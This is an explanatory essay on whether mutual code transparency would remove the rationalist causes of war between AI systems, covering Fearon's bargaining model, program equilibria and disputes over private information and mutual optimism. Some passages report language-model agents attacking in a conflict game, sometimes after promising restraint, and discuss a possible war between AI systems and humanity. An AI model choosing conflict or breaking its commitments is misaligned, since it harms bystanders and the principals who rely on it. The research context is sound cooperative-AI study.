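# Would Mutual Transparency Remove the Causes of War Between AI Systems?

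## Why do rational agents ever fight?

The bargaining theory of war, from political science and game theory, treats war as a failed negotiation. Two sides want the same territory, money or influence, and they can either settle or fight. Fighting destroys part of what they both want, so theorists look for whatever stops the two sides from settling. They developed the theory for states, but its reasoning holds for any parties that have goals, weigh risks and can hurt one another, so some researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

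Governments cannot directly inspect each other's intentions. An AI system is software, so in principle another system could read its code and work out what it will do. Under mutual transparency, each agent can read the other's decision procedure. Whether this would prevent war depends on why rational agents fight, and on whether knowing what another agent will do helps when neither can make binding commitments.

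*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gave the problem its modern form. Fearon set aside wars that may come from irrational leaders, or from leaders who leave the harm to soldiers and citizens, and asked how leaders who count all the losses could still end up fighting. However a war ends, both sides would have done better to agree on that same result beforehand and avoid the losses from fighting. This is true even when a leader judges that a war is worth the losses, which many historians considered enough to explain it. Economists call an outcome inefficient when some other available outcome is better for everyone, so a war in which both sides suffer losses is always inefficient in hindsight.

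### The bargaining range

Fearon represents the possible outcomes of a dispute as points on a line from 0 to 1. The outcome x might be the share of a territory that state A controls, with state B holding the remaining 1 − x. He models war as a costly lottery in which A wins everything with probability p and B wins everything otherwise. Whoever wins, fighting costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB, on the same scale as the prize.

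Suppose both sides are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average payoff of a gamble. A's expected value from war is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − cA, or p − cA. B's is 1 − p − cB. A prefers a settlement to war if x is greater than p − cA. B prefers it if 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − cB, or equivalently if x is less than p + cB. Both sides therefore prefer any settlement between p − cA and p + cB to war. This interval is the bargaining range.

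In Fearon's illustration, two people are dividing $100. If they agree on a split, they keep it. If they go to war, each pays $20 for a 50 percent chance of winning the whole $100, so war is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each of them. Neither should accept less than $30, but any split that gives each of them more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting. Each person's share can therefore fall anywhere between $30 and $70, and the width of that range, $40, equals the total cost of the war.

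Making one side stronger gets it a better deal but still gives it no reason to fight. If A has a 70 percent chance of winning, war is worth $50 to A and $10 to B, so both sides do better with any split that gives A between $50 and $90.

The costs of war in the model are relative to the stakes, so two states with little to gain from beating each other have a large cA and cB even if the war would do little damage. Agents with single-minded goals are more worrying, because if the prize matters vastly more to them than anything the fighting would destroy, the range of settlements that both prefer to war is narrow, and a small obstacle may keep them from reaching one.

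### What the result assumes

The two sides must know that there is one true chance of A winning, though they need not agree on what it is. If both people dividing the $100 are certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no split gives both of them that much. Even if each side puts its own chance at only 70 percent, no range remains of splits that both prefer to war. But rational parties know that they cannot both be right and that a range exists despite their disagreement, so they have good reason to look for it.

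Fearon also assumes that neither side likes to gamble, meaning that each likes half the prize at least as much as a coin toss for all of it. Risk aversion widens the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war, and two risk-averse sides would gain from settling even if fighting itself did no harm. A love of risk narrows the range and can eliminate it. Suppose each agent values half the prize at only a quarter of the whole. An even split then gives each of them 0.25, the war in the example gives 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and any uneven split leaves one of them with less than 0.25. Fearon likens a leader of this sort to a compulsive gambler and doubts that there have been many, with Hitler as a possible exception.

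Even these gamblers could, in principle, toss a coin for the whole prize instead of fighting, which would be worth 0.5 to each. Powell (2006) argues more generally in *War as a Commitment Problem* that the costs of fighting guarantee a bargaining range even for states that like risk. The difficulty is getting the parties to abide by the agreement.

The line from 0 to 1 also assumes that the prize can be divided into shares of any size, but some prizes, such as a throne, cannot. Fearon thinks indivisibility seldom matters by itself, because most disputes have many dimensions and the parties can add side payments.

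The last assumption is that cA and cB are positive, which means that neither side enjoys fighting for its own sake. This is easy to accept for most governments but less safe to assume for artificial agents, whose preferences come from a training process that their designers only partly control.

### Why anarchy and expected gains are not enough

The best-known explanation of war in international relations is anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above states to enforce their agreements. Kenneth Waltz, the theorist most closely associated with it, wrote that "war occurs because there is nothing to prevent it". Fearon accepts that anarchy matters but argues that it leaves war only partly explained. Nothing prevents the two people with $100 from fighting either, and they still do better by settling. Anarchy explains why states are able to use force, but not why they would choose to when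 a settlement would leave both sides better off. Arguments from the security dilemma, where one state arms to protect itself and so makes its neighbor less safe, have the same gap. The neighbor's fear is real, but the dilemma alone doesn't explain why the two states can't reach a deal.

Expecting to gain more than they lose is not enough reason for states to fight, although this is another popular explanation. In the $100 example, war has a positive expected value of $30 for each side, but both should still avoid it because a settlement can give each of them more.

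In Powell's version of the model, this reasoning holds even when one side is badly dissatisfied. Suppose A holds a tenth of a territory and has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the territory's value. War is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to A, four times what it has now, so its threat to fight is real. But B can let A have 0.4 and keep 0.6, while B's own expected value from fighting is only 0.4. Conceding leaves B 0.2 better off, which is the amount the war would have destroyed. When both sides have full information and war destroys value, B prefers to make the concession, however large it has to be.

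### The standard causes of war

An information problem arises when one side does not know the other's strength or willingness to fight, and the other has reason to mislead it. Ignorance alone would not create this problem, because the two sides could simply ask each other. But a weak side gains by appearing strong, so its rival has little reason to believe its claims and may rationally accept some risk of war in the hope of a better deal.

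A commitment problem arises when both sides prefer some settlement to war, but both know that one of them would later have reason to break it. This can happen even if neither side is mistaken about anything. A common cause is a power shift, which is a change over time in what each side could gain by fighting. For example, a rising state cannot credibly promise that it will not demand more once it is stronger.

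Indivisibility means that the prize cannot be shared out, so the few possible settlements may all fall outside the bargaining range. Fearon finds this explanation logically sound but less compelling than the other two, and Powell treats it as a kind of commitment problem.

How much transparency could help depends on the balance between these causes, because better knowledge most directly addresses the first. Most formal research in the decade after Fearon's article concentrated on information, and Powell thinks this focus left a good deal unexplained. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. Long wars continue even though the two sides usually know each other's capabilities and resolve quite well after a few years of combat.

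Powell's other case is Britain in 1939. British leaders were very uncertain about Hitler's aims during the 1930s, but as they learned more, they grew more confident that they faced an opponent whose demands they were unwilling to meet. Days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating a German demand for land in the east. This reading is disputable, since Germany may also have misjudged Britain's resolve. If Powell is right, though, learning more about an opponent can sometimes make war more likely.

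### A longer list for AI systems

*When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) extends Fearon's list of causes to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human capabilities or better. It assumes only that each agent maximizes expected utility, which means choosing whatever has the best average result by its own values and beliefs. It keeps Fearon's information and commitment problems and adds failure to coordinate and conflict in which the agent loses nothing it values.

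Fearon considered coordination problems, but thought it far-fetched that two states able to talk would miss a peaceful outcome if coordination were the only obstacle. He was discussing a situation in which both sides want the same outcome and each fears that the other will attack. Bargaining is harder, because each side wants a different point in the range. Each of the two people dividing the $100 might commit to taking no less than $60, guessing that the other will accept $40. Both demands lie inside the bargaining range, but they add up to $120. Clifton calls such commitments incompatible, and rational agents can make them. Game theorists usually assume that players reach an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by switching alone, but maximizing expected utility does not guarantee that they will.

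The other addition drops the premise that fighting hurts. An agent might want to frustrate another's goals, or might prefer punishing an opponent forever to accepting less than its favored terms. There may then be no settlement that every side prefers to conflict, in which case the conflict is not inefficient. Clifton considers such extreme preferences unlikely, but weaker versions, which he calls conflict-prone preferences, still shrink the bargaining range and so make the other causes more dangerous.

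Clifton claims that the list is complete apart from a few implausible cases, and supports this with an informal argument. The argument starts with agents that have no private information, can draw lots together, and can make conditional commitments, which are binding rules of the form "I do this if your rule does that". Kalai and colleagues proved in 2010 that such agents can reach, in equilibrium, any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone. So if every equilibrium is wasteful for agents without private information, either they cannot make these commitments, or the prize is indivisible and they cannot draw lots for it. Private information that agents cannot or will not disclose is a further cause of conflict.

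That accounts for games with no efficient equilibrium. When an efficient equilibrium exists, the agents may still settle into a worse one, or they may misjudge each other's strategies and reach no equilibrium. A stranger possibility is that an agent refuses to cooperate because it fears an opponent that punishes cooperators.

Clifton lists indivisibility among the causes of inefficient conflict in an appendix, but says in a footnote that a fight over an indivisible prize is not inefficient for the agents. Which classification is right depends on whether a lottery for the prize counts as an outcome the agents could have had, even if they have no means of running one.

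### What counts as war between AI systems

Some AI agents act for people. MIT Sloan (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate supplier deals, and militaries have begun to use AI tools that recommend actions to commanders. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) define conflict as any outcome, among parties whose interests partly clash, that could be improved for someone without making anyone else worse off. This definition is broad enough to cover both business and military settings, and it includes lawsuits and exhausted fisheries as well as warfare. They also point out that making each agent loyal to its own principal, the person or organization it acts for, does not prevent conflict, because even perfectly loyal agents take on their principals' disputes.

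Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's model to a possible war between humanity and AI systems with their own goals. War here means a large-scale, violent and sustained conflict fought for some goal. The AI side could be a single very capable agent, a swarm of identical copies, or a corporation or government made up of different systems. Goldstein argues that the structure of the game matters more than the structure of the players. If so, the model applies equally well when both sides are AI systems.

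In either case, cA and cB include only the costs that the agents themselves count. Human deaths count only if the agents, or the people they serve, care about them. A war could therefore be ruinous for bystanders but do little harm to the combatants, much as leaders can order wars in which the harm falls on citizens.

Current language models will choose conflict in simple games. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had pairs of agents, run on GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Sonnet or Gemini, choose in each period between attacking and doing nothing. Any attack ended the game. An agent's payoff was highest if it attacked an idle opponent, lower if neither attacked, lower still if both did, and lowest if it was attacked while idle. Each condition had 80 games. With no stated end point, 65 percent of games ended in war, almost always in the first period. All games ended in war when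 the agents were told that there were exactly ten periods, and 42.5 percent did when the agents could exchange messages.

The agents had nothing to divide in this game, so it does not test the bargaining range. In about half of the wars without messages, only one side attacked, which is the attacker's best result, so only the other half left both sides worse off than peace. But the agents had no secrets about strength or stakes, since both saw the same ranking of outcomes. They did not know what the opponent would do, and they could not bind themselves, so an agent could promise restraint and attack anyway. Chupilkin also had each agent write out its reasoning before the result of each period was known, and the opponent never saw that reasoning.

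## What can one AI system learn by reading another's code?

The payoffs in Chupilkin's game had the same ranking as those in the Prisoner's Dilemma, game theory's standard example of two parties who both do badly by following their own interests. In the simplest form of the dilemma, players A and B each move once, at the same time. Each either takes $1 for itself (defecting) or gives the other player $3 (cooperating).

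| | B cooperates | B defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A cooperates | $3 each | A gets $0, B gets $4 |
| A defects | A gets $4, B gets $0 | $1 each |

Whatever B does, A gets $1 more by defecting than by cooperating, and the same is true for B. Both therefore defect and get $1 each, although they would have gotten $3 each by cooperating. This happens even though both know all the payoffs. Promising to cooperate doesn't help, because whoever made the promise would still gain by breaking it.

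### Program games

Now suppose that A and B each write a computer program to make the choice, and that each program receives the other's source code as input. The programs' outputs are the players' moves, and the payoffs are the same as in the original game. This is called a program game. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs in which neither player could gain by submitting a different program while the other player's stayed the same.

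*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz 2004) gave the idea its name. The paper starts from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare. Its one-line program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the other program is identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both programs cooperate and each player gets $3. If B submits anything else, A's program defects, which leaves B with at most $1. The same is true for A, so neither player has a reason to switch.

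This works because the commitment is conditional. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out that an unconditional commitment can't solve the Prisoner's Dilemma. If A bound itself to cooperate whatever B did, B would defect and take the $4.

The condition also has to refer to the other player's program, not its move. In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) imagine two shops that both advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements. Other pairs of rules fit more than one outcome. In *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, Bastianello and Ismail (2021) describe two people who will each go on vacation if and only if the other does, so they might both go or both stay at home. Program games avoid these problems because both programs' texts are fixed before either program runs, so each pair of texts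 leads to one result as long as the programs finish running.

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium even when the programs can read each other's code. If A's program always defects, B can do no better than to submit one that always defects too. The cooperative equilibrium is also fragile, since adding a comment to one copy of Tennenholtz's program makes the two copies defect against each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to an all-out war between incompatible cliques. Two AI developers who had never spoken would be very unlikely to write the same text, so researchers looked for programs that respond to what the other program does.

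### Programs that prove things about each other

The program that Barasz and colleagues call FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates.

Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, though this is much less obvious. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove, and so on. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several talks what the two programs would do. After five minutes of discussion, around 95 percent wrongly guessed that the search for a proof would fail and the programs would defect.

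The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P itself. This condition is not automatically met, because a proof system cannot in general prove that whatever it proves is true. For two FairBots, let P be the statement that both cooperate. Reading their code shows that a proof of P would make both of them cooperate, which would make P true. P is therefore provable by Löb's theorem, so both searches for a proof succeed.

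Critch and colleagues also sketch how the proof avoids going round in circles:

1. Logicians can construct a sentence S that means "if S is provable, then both programs will cooperate".
2. Suppose that S has a proof. The proof system can verify this, and combining S with the fact that S is provable gives a proof that both programs will cooperate.
3. Each program cooperates once it has such a proof. So if S is provable, both programs cooperate. But this is exactly what S asserts, so the reasoning up to here is itself a proof of S.
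4. Since S is provable, both programs cooperate.

A real program cannot search forever, so it needs a limit on the length of the proofs it tries. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) shows that the result still holds if the limit is high enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) writes out the theory of these length-limited programs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

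The same logic can produce conflict. Critch and colleagues consider a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. The four steps above still work when "defect" replaces "cooperate", so two of these programs each find a proof that the other will defect, and both defect. This happens even though the program looks friendlier than FairBot, since it cooperates when it can't prove anything. Critch and colleagues warn that the same could happen to institutions that have been cooperating mainly because they don't understand each other well. Once they can inspect each other, each may defect because it expects the other to. Whether mutual transparency leads to peace therefore depends partly on what the agents do when they can't prove anything.

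FairBot has two weaknesses. It cooperates only when it can verify that the other program will cooperate, so it defects against a program that would have cooperated but whose code is too tangled to analyze. It also cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, even though it could have taken $4 from them. Barasz and colleagues designed a variant, PrudentBot, that corrects the second weakness. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects.

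### Programs that run each other

Proofs about a large neural network may be impossible to find in practice. A simpler approach is to run the other program and see what it does. The obvious version, which runs the opponent and copies its move, fails when both systems use it, because A's program runs B's, which runs A's again, and so on without ever finishing.

Oesterheld (2018) fixed this in *Robust program equilibrium* by adding some randomness. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program and copies the result. When two such programs meet, they still start running each other, but each new copy has a chance ε of simply cooperating, so eventually one does. The copy that was running it then cooperates too, and so on back up the chain until both original programs have cooperated. With ε at 1 percent, this takes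 about 100 steps on average. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

If B always defects, it gets $4 when A's program cooperates without looking, which happens with probability ε, and $1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 3ε dollars. Mutual cooperation gives B $3, so ε must be below two-thirds for B to do better by cooperating. If B defects only some of the time, its average falls between these two amounts.

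With three players, each copy must run two others, and when ε is small, new copies start faster than existing ones stop. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which fixes the number of simulation layers in advance.

Players do not need to agree on one of these designs beforehand. Oesterheld (2022) proved in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that FairBot and the simulating program cooperate with each other, essentially because a program that copies its opponent behaves toward FairBot much as another FairBot would. PrudentBot can also cooperate with both if it is written to accept the small chance that the simulating program cooperates with a defector. Tennenholtz's exact-copy program cooperates with none of them.

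### What conditional commitments can achieve

The Prisoner's Dilemma is an easy case because one pair of moves is good for both players. War over a prize is often harder. Kalai and colleagues give an example in which each player can fight or relinquish. Each gets 2 if both fight and 0 if both relinquish. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. Fighting is better for each player whatever the other does, and no pair of moves gives both of them more than 2.

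A fair coin toss to decide who relinquishes would be worth 5 to each player. Neither has to trust the other to toss it. Each player's commitment includes a number between 0 and 1, chosen without seeing the other's. The two commitments add the numbers and drop the whole part, so that 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. If the result is below 0.5, A gets the prize, and otherwise B does. If A picks its number at random, every result is equally likely whatever B picks, and vice versa. If B's commitment uses different odds, A's commitment is to fight, and B can then get no more than 2.

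Changing the lottery's odds can produce any division of the 10 that gives each player at least 2 on average. These divisions correspond to the bargaining range, because each player gets 2 from fighting. Without a shared lottery, the players do worse. The highest equal payoff they can get by choosing independently is an average of 3.125 each, when each fights with probability 5/8. Tennenholtz's general theorem covers only independent choices.

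Kalai and colleagues proved that the method works for every game with two players and a finite number of moves. With conditional commitments and shared randomness, any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each player at least what it can guarantee itself. An outcome is feasible if a combination of moves, or a lottery over combinations, produces it. What a player can guarantee itself is the highest payoff it can secure when the other player tries to minimize that payoff. The commitments are voluntary because each player can still play the original game without one.

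Clifton's argument about the causes of conflict starts from this theorem. The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the agents will reach, and mutual fighting is still one of the equilibria in the example.

### Being readable and being bound

These results depend on only part of what "transparency" can mean. The word can cover knowing four different things about an agent: its decision rule, its preferences, private facts such as its arsenal and plans, and that it is bound by the rule it has shown. A program game reveals each player's decision rule. It also assumes that the program each player submits is the program that runs, so the players are bound by the rules they show. Learning about preferences or private facts plays no part, because the theorems above assume that everyone knows the payoffs from the start.

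An agent's decision rule determines what it will do in each situation. The agent's code contains this rule, and a reader with enough skill can often extract the part that matters. But having the code doesn't always mean knowing the rule. The 95 percent who guessed wrong about FairBot had its complete definition in front of them, and computer scientists have proved that no method can work out the behavior of every possible program from its text.

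Preferences need not appear in the code. Filan (2026), in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, points out that the exact-copy program follows a fixed instruction without calculating expected utility. An owner who cares only about money could submit it, and so could one who would love to ruin B but wants the $3 more. B learns from the text how A's program will respond, but not how much A would mind a war. Knowing a player's preferences doesn't reveal the rule its program follows either. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, each player knows exactly what the other wants but can't tell from that whether the other has submitted FairBot.

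Private facts can stay hidden even when an AI system's decision rule and preferences are both visible. In the earlier example, two people divide $100, and fighting would cost each of them $20. If A's program accepts any share worth at least as much to A as war, B can read every line and still not know whether the least A will accept is $30 or $50, because that depends on whether A's chance of winning is 50 or 70 percent. The program may take that number from military data stored elsewhere. Most work on program games does not address this problem, although *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the folk theorem to agents that have private information and can reveal it conditionally.

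Inspecting a program can show what it would do if it ran, but does not guarantee that it will run. Suppose A and B show each other the exact-copy program, but either can replace its program after the inspection. A could swap in a program that always defects and get $4 against B's program, which has already checked the old text and will cooperate. B can do the same, and each can see that the other has this option. Both therefore defect and get $1, just as if neither had shown any code. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists changes made after inspection among the practical obstacles to program equilibrium, along with code that others can inspect only in part. Program games do not explain how an AI system might rule out such changes.

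A binding commitment that the other side can't read is also of doubtful use. Kalai and colleagues cite a disagreement among economists over whether hiring an agent with fixed instructions changes anything when the other side can't see the instructions. Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro argued in 1985 that it could not really change the equilibrium, while Chaim Fershtman and Ehud Kalai argued in 1993 that under a stricter definition of equilibrium it sometimes could.

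In an example from Critch and colleagues, two institutions inspect each other's policies, culture and staff, and find that each will cooperate once it knows the other will. They then sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate, and the prediction comes true. The statement isn't a contract and adds no means of enforcement, but the cooperation depends on more than knowledge. Each institution's policies and culture must also stay as the inspectors found them. If either could quietly change its policy the next day, the inspectors would know only what its policy had been when they looked.

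## Would reading the code end wars caused by private information?

If what A and B learn by inspecting each other stays true afterwards, inspection should help most with the information problem. It could show each side what the other has reason to hide or exaggerate.

### A gamble on the other side's strength

B holds a prize worth 1, and A threatens to fight for it. War would destroy 20 percent of the prize. A is either strong, with an 80 percent chance of winning, or weak, with a 40 percent chance. A knows which it is, but B does not. B makes a single offer, and A either accepts it or goes to war.

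War is worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 to a strong A and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to a weak one. Each type of A accepts any offer at least as good as war, so B only needs to consider offering 0.64 or 0.32.

| B's offer to A | B's payoff if A is weak | B's payoff if A is strong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.16, after a war |

The 0.16 is B's 20 percent chance of winning the 0.8 that survives the war. If B thinks A is strong with probability q, the low offer is worth 0.68(1 − q) + 0.16q, or 0.68 − 0.52q. This is more than 0.36 whenever q is below 0.32/0.52, or about 0.62. At q = 0.5, the low offer is worth 0.42 to B, so B makes it despite an even chance of war. A lower offer leaves B with more if A accepts but makes A less likely to accept, which theorists call the risk-return trade-off.

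*Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (Slantchev and Tarar, 2011) gives a general formula for the threshold. It divides the gap between the two offers by the sum of that gap and the total value that war destroys. Here the threshold is 0.32/(0.32 + 0.2), or about 0.62. A more destructive war makes B more careful. If war destroyed half the prize, the two offers would be 0.4 and 0.2, and B would gamble only if q were below about 0.29.

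If B can read A's type, it offers 0.64 to a strong A and 0.32 to a weak one. Both accept, so there is no war. At q = 0.5, B's average payoff rises from 0.42 to 0.52. The extra 0.1 is the average loss from B's gamble, which had an even chance of destroying 0.2. B gets all of this gain because it makes the only offer, and A does as well as before. If q is above 0.62, however, a weak A loses by being readable, because it gets 0.32 instead of the 0.64 B would have offered without knowing its type.

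Wars of this kind can happen even when the sides can make more than one offer. Leventoğlu and Tarar (2008) note that Powell found them in models with a potentially endless series of offers and counteroffers. But according to Slantchev and Tarar, Leventoğlu and Tarar's own results show that when neither side has all the bargaining power, there can be other equilibria in which nobody takes this gamble.

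B may also be unsure how much the other side minds the costs of fighting. In Fearon's version, the uninformed side faces the same gamble even though both sides agree on the chance that each would win. Inspection therefore has to reveal an agent's preferences as well as its strength.

### Why inspection can work where talk fails

A strong A would like to tell B that it is strong. But if B offered 0.64 to every A that said so, a weak A would say so too and get 0.64 instead of 0.32. B therefore learns nothing from the claim. Fearon proves that in a model of this kind, announcements that don't themselves change either side's payoffs don't change the risk of war, as long as the side making the demand doesn't choose it at random.

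He finds the same problem in the crisis that led to the First World War. On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but German leaders expected Russia to say this whether or not it would fight. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state, Gottlieb von Jagow, had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

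A state can make its message more believable by doing something expensive, such as mobilizing troops. This works only if a weaker state, or one less willing to fight, would be reluctant to do the same. Actions that create a real risk of war meet this condition easily, so a state may have to risk war to show that it is serious.

Inspection is different because if A is weak, it has nothing to show that would make it look strong. Governments and armies have sometimes done something similar. Lindsey (2018) describes the siege of Fort Niagara in 1759, when the British let the French commander meet the defeated officers of a French relief force so that he could confirm the two sides' relative strength. In 1887, during difficult negotiations with Russia, Bismarck showed the Russian ambassador a copy of his secret treaty with Austria. In both cases the other side could check the evidence for itself,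 and the side that revealed it lost little by doing so.

Japan had no such option before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved over the previous decade. Fearon argues that Japan would have been willing to compromise but could not simply announce how good its forces were, because Russia would have had no reason to believe it. Inspection could have corrected Russia's estimate, though it might also have exposed plans that worked only while they were secret.

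To prevent war, inspection doesn't need to reveal who would win. Suppose A doesn't know whether it is strong or weak either, and both sides think the two are equally likely. Both then put A's chance of winning at 60 percent, which makes war worth 0.48 to A and 0.32 to B. B offers 0.48, A accepts, and B keeps 0.52. B is as uncertain about A's strength as before, but the uncertainty doesn't cause a war because both sides share it.

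### Strength that the code does not contain

Fearon's examples of private information include military capabilities, strategy and tactics, a population's willingness to keep fighting, and what other states intend to do. An AI system's code might contain its strategy and determine how willing it is to fight, but it would not necessarily contain how many working missiles the system has or what an ally intends to do.

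Some of these facts are already visible from outside. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that satellites can show a rival's military equipment and help estimate the capacity of its data centers. It is much harder to tell from a distance which algorithms a data center is running and what they can do. Reading code would therefore help most with learning about a rival's algorithms, where other ways of gathering intelligence are weakest.

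B might also ask to see the data from which A's program estimates its own strength. But if B trusted those data, the owner of a weak A could gain by inflating them. The program would then actually estimate that A was strong and refuse anything below 0.64. If B suspected the trick and offered 0.32, A's program would refuse, and the two would fight a war that even a weak A's owner did not want. To prevent this, B would have to check the weapons and sensors behind the data, or have some other reason to trust the data.

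### When the same facts lead to different beliefs

Even if A and B have all the same facts, they might disagree about who would win. Suppose war would destroy 20 percent of the prize, and A puts its own chance of winning at 80 percent, while B puts A's chance at only 40 percent. A then values war at 0.64 of the prize and will accept no less. B expects to win 60 percent of the time, so it values war at 0.48 and will give up no more than 0.52, which means no split satisfies both. With 20 percent of the prize destroyed, this happens whenever the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 125 percent.

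Fearon argues that rational agents could not be in this position. He relies on the economist John Harsanyi, who held that rational agents with the same information about an uncertain event should have the same beliefs about it. Emotion can make leaders overconfident, and a complicated war can lead analysts to different conclusions from the same evidence, but Fearon counts both as limits on rationality. If he is right, fully rational agents that shared all their information would agree on the odds. Real AI systems are not fully rational either, so two of them might analyze the same data differently.

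Harsanyi's view depends on the agents' priors, which are the beliefs they hold before seeing any evidence. Smith and Stam (2004), in *Bargaining and the Nature of War*, model two nations that start with different priors about who would win a war fought to the end. The nations can bargain while they fight, and the course of the war gives both evidence about who is right. In the model, a new dispute is less likely to lead to fighting if the previous war was long.

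Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, object that this explains very little. They compare it to saying that nations fight because they like to. They argue that if differences in education, culture and experience make two nations disagree, these are differences in information, and a model should treat them that way.

They also show that agents with the same prior can react differently to the same news. Suppose there are six equally likely situations, and A would win a war in situations 1 and 2. A knows privately that the situation is 2, 5 or 6, while B knows privately that it is 2, 3 or 5. Both put A's chance of winning at one-third. Now both learn that it isn't situation 3. A's estimate stays at one-third, but B's rises to one-half. Inspection can remove this sort of disagreement, because if A and B could read each other's information, both would know that the situation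 was 2 or 5, and they would agree on one-half.

Smith and Stam (2006) reply in *Divergent Beliefs in "Bargaining and the Nature of War"* that differing priors are useful for studying how rational opponents settle their disagreements through war. Whether transparency would remove such differences between AI systems depends partly on where the differences come from. If A is confident because of training data that B has never seen, B can study the data and may revise its beliefs. If a designer gave A a more optimistic starting assumption, B can find the assumption in the code but has no reason to adopt it.

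### Does optimism on both sides cause war?

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength, an explanation known as mutual optimism. *Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay 2007) challenges this explanation with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. If both agree to play, the higher number wins 1 from the lower, and each player pays a small fee. If either refuses, nobody wins or pays anything.

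Suppose Alice and Bob each play only with a 4 or higher, since a 4 beats the average roll. Alice's 4 can then at best tie, so she should refuse with a 4, and so should Bob. If both play only with a 5 or a 6, they should refuse with a 5 for the same reason. If both play only with a 6, they always tie and lose the fee, so in equilibrium they never play.

Fey and Ramsay prove that private information cannot lead to war through mutual optimism if both sides start from a common prior, each can see when war is about to happen, and war requires both to choose it. An opponent's willingness to fight is evidence that the opponent is strong, and a rational agent takes this into account. The result still holds under some failures of rationality, including a tendency to ignore bad news. Under these conditions, the two sides would not need to inspect each other to avoid such a war.

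Slantchev and Tarar reject the condition that both sides must choose war, because it lets one side impose peace on an opponent that would rather fight. They give the example of a hotline that B can use to reopen talks whenever A decides to attack. B would then never have to concede anything, and A would be stuck with terms worse than war. Without the hotline, war occurs in the two-type example exactly when B is optimistic enough to make the low offer and A is strong. They count this as mutual optimism.

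In that example, B can infer from a refusal that A is strong, so B would like to make a better offer before the fighting starts. Slantchev and Tarar show that B may not be able to infer this if A could have any of three levels of strength. After A rejects the lowest offer, B may still think that A is probably only moderately strong and make a second offer that the strongest A would also refuse.

In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) reply that optimism cannot be mutual when only one side is uncertain. They also show that if either side can start a war alone, one optimistic side is enough to create a risk of war. War is possible even when neither side is optimistic. If side B attacks, there will be a war whatever side A does, so A should choose as if B will not attack. An opponent that does not attack is more likely to be weak, so attacking can look better to A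 than A's own information suggests.

Much of this dispute is over whether to call the cause "mutual optimism". Both pairs of researchers accept that private information about strength can lead to war when one side can start it alone, which is the case where inspection would help. Fey and Ramsay also concede that differing priors can lead to war even when war requires both sides to choose it.

### Betting on a disagreement

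If A and B have different beliefs and each knows what the other believes, they may be able to make a deal that both prefer to a fixed split. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives an example in which Alice and Bob are about to receive a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green. If they agree that Alice gets the whole cake when it is red and Bob gets it when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an equal split.

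*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) applies this to two parties, such as rival nations, that are considering building one AI system to serve both instead of racing to build their own. Critch proves that if the system's policy cannot be improved for one party without making it worse for the other, the system must give more weight over time to the party whose beliefs better predict what the system observes. The proof assumes that each party knows the other's beliefs and has already made any resulting changes to its own, a condition that mutual transparency could help meet.

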